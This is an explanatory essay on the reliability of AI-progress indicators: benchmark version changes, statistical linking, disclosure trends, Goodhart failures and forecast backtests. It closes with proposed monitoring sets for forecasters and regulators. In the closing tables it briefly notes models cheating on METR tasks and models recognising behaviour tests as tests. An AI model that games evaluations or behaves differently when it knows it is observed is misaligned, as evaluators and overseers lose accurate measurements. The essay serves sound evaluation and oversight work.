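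Goldschlag shows that the ratio also differs between American industries, so it will change if AI spreads faster in some industries than in others. If the ratio was 2.5 in 2023, about 9% of firms would have used AI for some purpose that year, and this broad use would have grown only 2.4-fold by August 2026, even if use in production grew 3.3-fold. Both growth figures would be correct because they describe different activities.

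The bureau could have tested the ratio by asking a random half of firms the old question for a few months. Without such a test, the data support only a range of about three- to fourfold. Growth during 2026 needs no conversion, since every reading uses the new wording.

A change in weighting can shift a series as much as a change in wording. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November and January, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Switching from the unweighted to the weighted figure would multiply the series by about 1.8.

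### An index that changed three times in five weeks

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages about ten tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 when it came out on 3 September 2026. The company updated the index to version 4.2 the next day and to version 4.3 three days later, when Astra's score fell to 53.

The company's announcements, and its launch-day comments as the programmer Simon Willison quoted them, give these scores:

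| Model | Before version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Subtracting a constant from the old scores doesn't reproduce the new ones. The other three models lost 13 points on average, which would have put Astra at 48. No formula that uses only the old score can reproduce the new scores, because Astra and Sol had the same score on the old version and are six points apart on the new one.

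Version 4.3 includes a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, on which Astra leads Sol by 19.2 points. The test has 10% of the weight, so it accounts for about 1.9 of the six points.

Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, because the leading models had saturated it. Tests with private questions or answers went from 20% of the weight to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3, which makes the index harder to game. Artificial Analysis had held back updates during several major launches to keep the index stable. This kept the launch scores comparable with one another, but several changes then arrived together.

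Smaller changes can also shift scores. In early August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly. An observer who didn't know this could have mistaken the rise for progress.

The index has since moved to version 5.0.1. Only three of its nine tests, with 20% of the weight, appear in version 4.3 under the same name and version. Artificial Analysis does keep some parts steady. One test, AA-Briefcase, uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing models in pairs and can shift whenever new models join. The company therefore fixes one model's rating at 1,000 and freezes each new model's rating for use in the index. Raschka points out that the separately published ratings can still change, so the index may not match an average of the latest results.

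The index is therefore good for comparing models within one version. For a longer trend, it is safer to follow a single unchanged test, or to run older models on the new version.

### Linking two versions of a test

Costa writes the relation between two versions as

$$g(\text{new}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(\text{old}) + \varepsilon$$

where *g* is the scale of the comparison, such as a logarithm, *α* is a shift, *β* is a slope and *ε* is error. On a logarithmic scale, a slope of 1 means that the new values are a constant multiple of the old ones, as the Census conversion assumed.

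METR's time horizons do not appear to follow this pattern. Costa compares seven systems that METR measured on both its old and new task sets (Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1) and estimates a slope of 1.206 on a log2 scale, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old tasks therefore corresponds to a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new ones, with an interval from 2.0 to 2.6. Leaving out any one system gives a factor between 2.2 and 2.4.

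The difference grows with the size of the rise. A 16-fold rise (four doublings) on the old tasks becomes a rise of about 28-fold on the new ones, with a range of 17 to 47. A doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would become 5.8 months on the new ones, with no change in the models. Anyone who joins old values to new ones without converting them may mistake this for an acceleration.

Seven systems is a small sample, and Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact. Random error in those horizons would tend to make the estimated slope too low, though errors shared by the two task sets could offset this. The interval only just excludes a slope of 1. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take 31 systems, if the additional systems were as noisy and as spread out as the first seven. Choosing some very weak and very strong systems would reduce that number.

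Anchor systems are systems measured on both versions of a test. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, make good anchors because anyone can keep a copy and run it again, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a closed model. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of open-weight models repeatedly. Running both versions on every newly released system for a period serves the same purpose and also covers the newest systems, which an old panel can't.

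Shared questions can also make two tests comparable. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes two versions of a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. The second version used harder questions, so the overall scores were no longer comparable. But some tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench appeared in both, and the paper proposes assigning each of these tasks the same difficulty value in both versions to put the models on one scale. AI testers have an advantage over school examiners here because every model can answer every question, which is rarely feasible with people (*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 2025).

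### Fixed-parameter calibration

A related method, fixed-parameter calibration, makes it possible to add tests without changing earlier results. It is standard in human testing, and *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI models. Many statistical indexes instead estimate all models and tests together, so adding a test can change the scores of old models.

They first use the answers of many reference models to estimate the properties of the questions in one dataset, and choose a representative sample of those questions as anchors. For each new dataset, they estimate its questions' properties while holding the existing anchors' properties fixed. They then choose anchors from the new dataset and fix their properties too. A later model answers only the anchors, and they use its results to predict its score on the full datasets.

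In tests with more than 400 models, 100 anchor questions per dataset predicted scores on the full dataset to within 2–3 percentage points on average. The predicted and true rankings of the models had a correlation of at least 0.9. Picking the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones gave larger errors than picking a representative set.

The method needs many models. On one of the two sets of tests, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100, but METR's horizons cover only 26 of the systems in Costa's record. Errors of 2–3 points are also larger than many gaps between leading models. Since Habba and colleagues added existing datasets in random order, their experiments don't show how well the method works when each new dataset is much harder than the last.

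*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that anchors measure a model poorly when it is much stronger or weaker than the models used to choose them, and proposes generating new questions close to the limit of the model's ability. Leaked anchors cause a subtler problem, because they can distort the difficulty assigned to new datasets. Suppose a newer model's true ability is 1 on a logistic scale like Epoch AI's, but leaked answers make it look like 2. If the model scores 27% on a new dataset, the calibration will set that dataset's difficulty at 3 instead of 2. Every later model tested on the dataset will then seem one unit better than it is.

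Errors also accumulate over successive links. Four links with independent errors of 3 points each leave a combined error of 6 points.

Publishers of a series should keep a revision log. Each entry should give the date and reason for the change, the cases measured with both the old and new methods, the resulting conversion between them with its uncertainty, and whether earlier values were revised. Publishers should also keep the old values available. A forecaster who used METR's January horizons, for example, needs to know that the lower figures published later reflect a correction. Charts should show the change too. Poleg handles this well by plotting the two Census questions as separate lines with a visible break.

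### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the public data could not support this without strong assumptions, so he audited the data instead. His record stops at 12 August 2026 and covers 62 systems and 12 benchmark versions. It also lists 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections, from 27 sources.

Forecasting capability from compute requires systems for which both are known. Only seven of the 62 have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon.

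| Systems | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

More compute estimates for closed models would help, and so would measuring the horizons of open-weight models.

The evidence also comes from few places. Of 71 events that report a substantive quantity, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme supplied 52, or 73%. Only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications. Costa summarises the concentration with the Herfindahl index,

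$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

where *sᵢ* is each source's share of the events. Here *H* is 0.542, and 1/*H* is 1.85, so the record is about as concentrated as if it had fewer than two equally large sources. An error in METR's method could therefore affect most of the record at once. The 52 results share tasks and a fitting procedure, so they can't confirm one another as separate studies would.

The audit is one author's preprint. Costa chose the systems partly for the compute analysis he had planned, and names four that he left out, so none of these percentages describes AI systems in general. The 73% also depends on how he counts events, since a single METR result and a field experiment with hundreds of participants each count as one. The shortage of systems with both measurements is a more robust finding because it follows from who publishes what, though a different selection would change the exact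 number.

### Whether developers disclose less

The lack of compute estimates for the closed 2026 models in Costa's record suggests, but doesn't prove, that developers have become more secretive. Outsiders produce many of the estimates, often some time after a release, so the newest models usually have the most gaps. A fairer comparison would use the share of each year's models that had an estimate within, say, six months of release.

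The best-known measure of disclosure is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were especially secretive about training data and compute. But the 2025 edition added criteria and companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. If five companies each scored 60 in both years and three newcomers each scored 20, the average would fall from 60 to 45 without any company disclosing less.

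Together, these sources make it likely that outsiders know less about how leading models are trained than they used to. They are weaker evidence that disclosure has declined in general. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how far AI automates their research, about which little information was available in earlier years.

Selective disclosure can reverse a trend. Suppose four models use 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute, and the next year's four use 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the developers of the two largest new models don't disclose their compute, the average published figure falls from 3.75 to 3. Costa therefore warns against treating missing compute figures as missing at random. A forecaster can instead give a range that covers plausible values for the undisclosed models.

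### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which an indicator can stop tracking its target.

| Kind | How it happens | Example in AI | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest value also selects for luck | A developer publishes the best of many test runs | Test the chosen model again |
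| Extremal | A relation that held in the usual range fails at extreme values | Lines of code rise 17-fold and releases only 1.3-fold | See whether the relation weakens towards the extremes |
| Causal | People raise the indicator, but it never caused the target to rise | Managers order more token use because their best engineers use many tokens | Raise the indicator for a random group and measure the target |
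| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the indicator | A developer trains its model on leaked test questions | Compare results on public and private questions |

Regressional failure can create a trend when the only change is more testing. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model on a benchmark with a standard error of 3 points and publishes the best score. That score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. With 100 versions it will be about 7.5 points too high, so the published score rises by almost 2 points although the model is no better.

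These failures need different remedies. Private questions, which Artificial Analysis has been adding to its index, make adversarial failure harder. They also help against regressional failure if the developer can't use them to choose a version. They don't help against causal failure, as when a manager orders more token use after misunderstanding why the best engineers use so many tokens.

More than one kind of Goodhart effect can occur at once. When a company rewards employees for using tokens, some will waste tokens deliberately (adversarial), while others will sincerely follow the advice to use more but gain nothing from it (causal). Punishing waste would address only the deliberate waste. Dropping the reward would help with both problems, and the token count might then become informative again.

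## Testing which indicators predict, and assembling a set

A series can stay comparable from year to year and still not help predict anything. A forecaster can test whether an indicator predicts by running a backtest, which means choosing a past date, making a forecast from the indicator using only what had been published by then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. The data should exclude later corrections. For example, a backtest that starts in February 2026 should use METR's January horizons without the corrections METR made in March.

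The error means little by itself, since a quantity that barely moves is easy to forecast. The tester therefore compares it with the error of a simple rule, such as assuming no change or extending the past trend:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the indicator}}{\text{error of the simple rule}}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts and 0 means no improvement on the rule. If the skill is negative, the forecaster would have done better to ignore the indicator.

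### Release date, compute and general capability

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues backtested several indicators on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They split the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated.

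Each forecast started from either a model's release date or its training compute. Some methods used that to predict the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a general-capability score, then converted it to a benchmark score. One general-capability score was PC-1, the weighted combination of results on the other benchmarks that best captures the differences between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

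| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Predicting the score directly from the date amounts to extending the trend, so it can serve as the simple rule. Measured against that rule, the combination of date and PC-1 has a skill of 0.34, and compute alone has 0.05. Compute did poorly even though the test gave it an advantage by supplying the later models' actual compute, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

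Release date is a good guide to the scores of the best models, but it is less useful for judging a particular model because weak and strong models can come out on the same day. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, rather than only the best, the typical error was 14.6 points using release date, 10.2 using compute and 6.8 using PC-1.

Few models are ever the best of their time, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. The gap between 8.2 and 9.5 could therefore be due to chance, and the backtest can't show how any of these methods performs over several years.

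### What happened by the end of 2025

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast three benchmarks for January 2026, using release date and Elo. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the outcomes and the forecasts that 421 survey respondents made for the same benchmarks.

| Measure | Starting value | Pimpale and colleagues | Median of the survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
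| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey's average error was about 10 points, compared with about 30 for a forecast of no change, which gives a skill of 0.67. On SWE-bench Verified alone, the survey's error was 7.1 points and the no-change forecast's was 9.2, so the forecasters did only slightly better.

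A statistical trend and a crowd of forecasters both predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, by similar amounts. This suggests a problem with the indicators, though some of the crowd may have been extending the same trends. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a model could reach 100% on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's audit implies that a model can legitimately reach only about 84%, and both forecasts were higher than that. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because other analyses had found only 5–10% of problems to be faulty and at least one of the models it had tested had solved each of 87% of the problems. But models can pass faulty tests by luck or from memory, so the 87% doesn't rule out that faulty problems held scores down.

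Cybench probably rose faster because developers had not yet put much effort into it. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. Better harnesses had made much less difference on Cybench, so there was more left to gain from them. A forecaster who uses a neglected benchmark has to predict how much effort developers will put into it as well as how good their models will be.

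The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 relied on simple harnesses and only eight models. It predicted that models would match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that level by the end of 2025, which is inside the interval, but the interval was so wide that almost any outcome would have been. The final score of 1.13 also covers only five of the seven tasks.

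Forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which grew 4.8-fold when many forecasters expected it to double or triple. The starting value was partly out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct starting value, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. A similar question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. An observer who relies on a company's own scale therefore needs a replacement ready in case the company drops part of it.

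### The expert panel and the time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

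The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as experts had on three earlier benchmarks. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, so the experts' forecast was about three problems too low. The 95% interval around five out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%, which includes the forecast, so a test this small can't show much about either the models or the experts.

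The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon is more informative. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the published value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the average since 2019. If the median expert had assumed the four-month doubling time of recent years, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

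Part of the surprise came from the indicator's delay. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, so the panel's starting value of 1.5 hours was already out of date. New values also arrive in jumps, whenever METR finishes testing a model. Anyone using the horizon should check which models METR has not yet measured before extrapolating the trend.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and finds that, overall, reality moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

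| Indicator | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | | 104% of the scenario's pace, or 66% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The time horizon has two grades because the curve originally published with the scenario contained an error, and the higher grade uses a corrected curve. The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category gives 58–66%.

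Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, got a poor grade for a different reason. AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down, so the forecasters started from too high a value. By late 2025, their estimate had only reached the level they had assumed for the beginning of the year. Uplift had grown a good deal, but the grade didn't reflect this because nobody had measured the starting point well.

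In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to 70–90%, partly by dropping old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up. In the forecast, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace means AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2027, while progress at 60% would delay that to early 2028.

### Lists that others have proposed

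Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, starts with a slow and a fast scenario and looks for observations that would tell them apart. Signs of the fast one include:

- reasoning models that also improve at tasks without clear right answers
- agents that people trust with jobs lasting hours, and that resist scams
- adoption by ordinary users who don't rearrange their work around AI
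- data-centre spending that keeps growing geometrically
- about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models

How much a sign is worth depends on how likely it is in each scenario:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{fast})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{slow})}$$

Suppose someone considers the fast and slow scenarios equally likely. A sign that has a 90% chance of appearing in the fast scenario and an 80% chance in the slow one raises the probability of the fast scenario only to 53%. A sign with chances of 60% and 15% raises it to 80%. The saturation of FrontierMath's hardest tier is weak evidence, because Newman's slow scenario also includes ever better results on that benchmark. Reliable work on messy tasks would be much stronger evidence.

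Newman thinks the most important sign is how much AI speeds up AI research, but leaves it off the list because the public may not be able to see it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third in the 2025 survey, wants companies to publish it. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra would ask what share of code changes were both written and reviewed mostly by AI, since this shows where people have largely left the process. Cotra also wants randomised trials of AI's effect on productivity, and wants companies to report their best internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months. At present a company can wait until it releases a model to announce the model's score.

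Companies may object to publishing such figures. An industry average would not hide much, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess which was which. A government agency could collect the figures in confidence, but Cotra doubts that a small agency could interpret them quickly or convince others to act.

Sarma and colleagues tie some indicators to decisions. They would reconsider long timelines if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. The second trigger needs a more precise definition. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads 26% of the company's research work and at least collaborates on more than 90%, so the trigger may or may not have been met, depending on which level counts as "substantially automated".

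AI Futures Project uses three indicators to forecast when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers. The time horizon is the easiest of them to measure, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. (Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his estimate from three years to one in early 2026.) Revenue is also measurable but only indirectly related to programming. The group gives coding uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level would be enough. In a simple version of the method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so that

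$$\text{months left} = T \times \log_2\frac{U_{\text{end}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

where *T* is the doubling time in months and *U* is the uplift. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a current uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months. If the current uplift were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it would take 13 months. At 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, it would take 44. The target is clearer, but the starting point is so uncertain that it can move the forecast by two and a half years.

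### Task tests or economic measures

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, and cited revenue as support. Gregory Lewis prefers economic measures, and Cotra wants to see real productivity gains before raising an alarm.

Those who favour task tests can point out that testers can measure a new model within weeks, whereas revenue also depends on prices, sales staff and how fast customers reorganise. Those who favour economic measures reply that tests leave out the hard parts of a job, such as unclear goals and results that nobody can easily check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports this reply. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will reach horizons of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check, far beyond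 their horizons on METR's tasks. A single horizon therefore depends heavily on how easy the tasks are to check.

The 2025 results don't show which indicators are better. Benchmarks were easier to forecast than revenue, but a measure can be easy to forecast without being informative about AI progress. People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 also forecast the results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters can agree about future scores and disagree about what the scores mean for the world.

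A better test would be to predict next year's revenue twice, once from past revenue alone and once with a capability index added, and check whether adding the index reduced the error. None of the tests described here did this. AI Futures Project finds that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points (about a year of progress) on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the group fitted this relation to past data, and already expects growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

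Until someone runs that test, the choice should depend on what is being forecast. Task tests suit forecasts of what the next models will be able to do, and economic measures suit forecasts of employment or developers' budgets. A lasting gap between the two would suggest that the tests no longer represent useful work.

### Why agreement can mislead

The AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. How much more depends on whether the methods tend to be wrong together. If *n* indicators are equally precise and every pair of them has errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as precise as the average of

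$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent indicators. Six indicators with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 6 / 5 = 1.2 independent ones. If each gives a date with a standard error of six months, averaging six independent indicators would reduce the error to 2.4 months, but averaging these six reduces it only to 5.5. Adding more of the same kind can never bring the total above 1.25, whereas adding one equally precise indicator with unrelated errors would raise it from 1.2 to 2.2.

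Correlations between published values are only a rough guide to correlations between errors. Ho and colleagues found an *R*² of 0.85 between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Some of that reflects real differences in capability, because better models do better on both measures. But both measures also lean towards coding and self-contained problems, so both would be wrong if progress on such problems stopped carrying over to other work. The AI Futures Project's three methods share a model of future compute growth, and the same people chose the inputs for all of them. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

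### A set for a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the capability of the best systems over the next two years. No single series meets all six requirements (relevance, lead time, coverage, room on the scale, resistance to gaming and comparability), so the set combines series with different faults. The thresholds in the last column are judgments based on recent growth rates.

| Indicator and role | Source | Known weakness | Replace it when | Reading that would change the forecast |
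|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index: the main trend | Epoch AI | Leans towards mathematics and coding | Few of its tests still separate the best models | A rise of under 8 or over 22 points in a year |
| 80% time horizon: converts the trend into working time | METR | Few long tasks; cheating | The best models pass nearly all the longest tasks | Less than threefold or more than twentyfold growth in a year |
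| New private benchmark: checks for gaming | Independent testers | Narrow; small samples | The best score is within two standard errors of the maximum | No progress in a year while the index rises normally |
| Developers' total compute: early warning of a slowdown | Epoch AI's estimates | Mixes research with serving customers | Companies publish research compute separately | Less than a doubling in a year |
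| Booked revenue: a check from outside testing | Company accounts | Depends on prices and distribution | Accounting rules change; report both versions for a year | Two flat quarters while the index rises and prices hold steady |
| Coding uplift: early warning of an acceleration | Randomised trials | Rare, and soon out of date | Developers refuse to work without AI | A trial that finds a speed-up of fivefold or more |

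The forecast comes from the index, which has the longest comparable record. The time horizon uses the 80% success rate because the 50% horizon has already passed 16 hours, the longest METR can measure reliably. The horizon should not count as independent confirmation of the index's trend. Revenue and compute are more useful for that because their errors come from different sources.

Trials of uplift are scarce, so forecasters may need a substitute between trials. Epoch AI (2026) uses language models to estimate how long engineers' work in a public code repository would have taken without AI. It says the results suggest uplift but are not causal evidence, because nobody did the same work without AI.

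The set leaves out the training compute of individual models, which added little to the predictions in the backtest and is now rarely public. It also omits token counts and the share of code written by AI, because both can rise even if the models don't improve.

### A set for a public body

A public body that watches for danger has to notice harmful changes early, including in unreleased models. Unlike a forecaster, it can require companies to hand over data.

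| Indicator and role | Source | Known weakness | Replace it when | Reading that would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on defended test networks: cyber capability | AISI or a similar institute | Depends on the token budget | Several models succeed in most runs | Three full completions in ten runs |
| Novices' success at laboratory tasks: biological capability | Randomised trials | Slow; models are old by publication | The leading models change substantially | A success rate clearly higher with AI than without |
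| Misbehaviour in fixed scenarios and in real use: behaviour | Independent testers and company logs | Models may recognise tests | Models often identify the scenarios as tests | A rising rate in real use, whatever the tests show |
| Code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed, with comprehension audits: oversight | Companies, checked by auditors | Definitions differ between companies | AI reviews nearly all changes; rely on the audits | Staff can't explain an important change |
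| Best internal scores, every three months: unreleased models | Companies | Companies may test selectively | The tests saturate | An internal lead of over 7 index points, about six months of progress |
| Serious incidents by date, with amount of use: harm | Mandatory reports | Late and incomplete | The legal definition changes; count both ways for a year | One severe incident, or a doubled rate per use under unchanged rules |

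An alarm from any one of these six indicators should be enough to prompt action, so they should not be averaged. A model that can complete attacks on a defended network is dangerous even if the other five readings are reassuring. Acting on single alarms will lead to more false alarms. If each indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the chances are independent, there is a 26% chance of at least one. The response to a single alarm should therefore begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as repeating the test with more runs or delaying a release by a few weeks.

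Duplication is more useful here than in the forecaster's set. AISI and OpenAI reported different numbers of completed attacks for the same model, and only someone with both figures would know to ask why. A second source also helps if the first is discontinued, as when OpenAI removed its persuasion category.

The body should publish its thresholds for action, because companies could otherwise argue about the limit after a model had crossed it. It should keep the test questions and scenarios private so that companies don't train their models on them.
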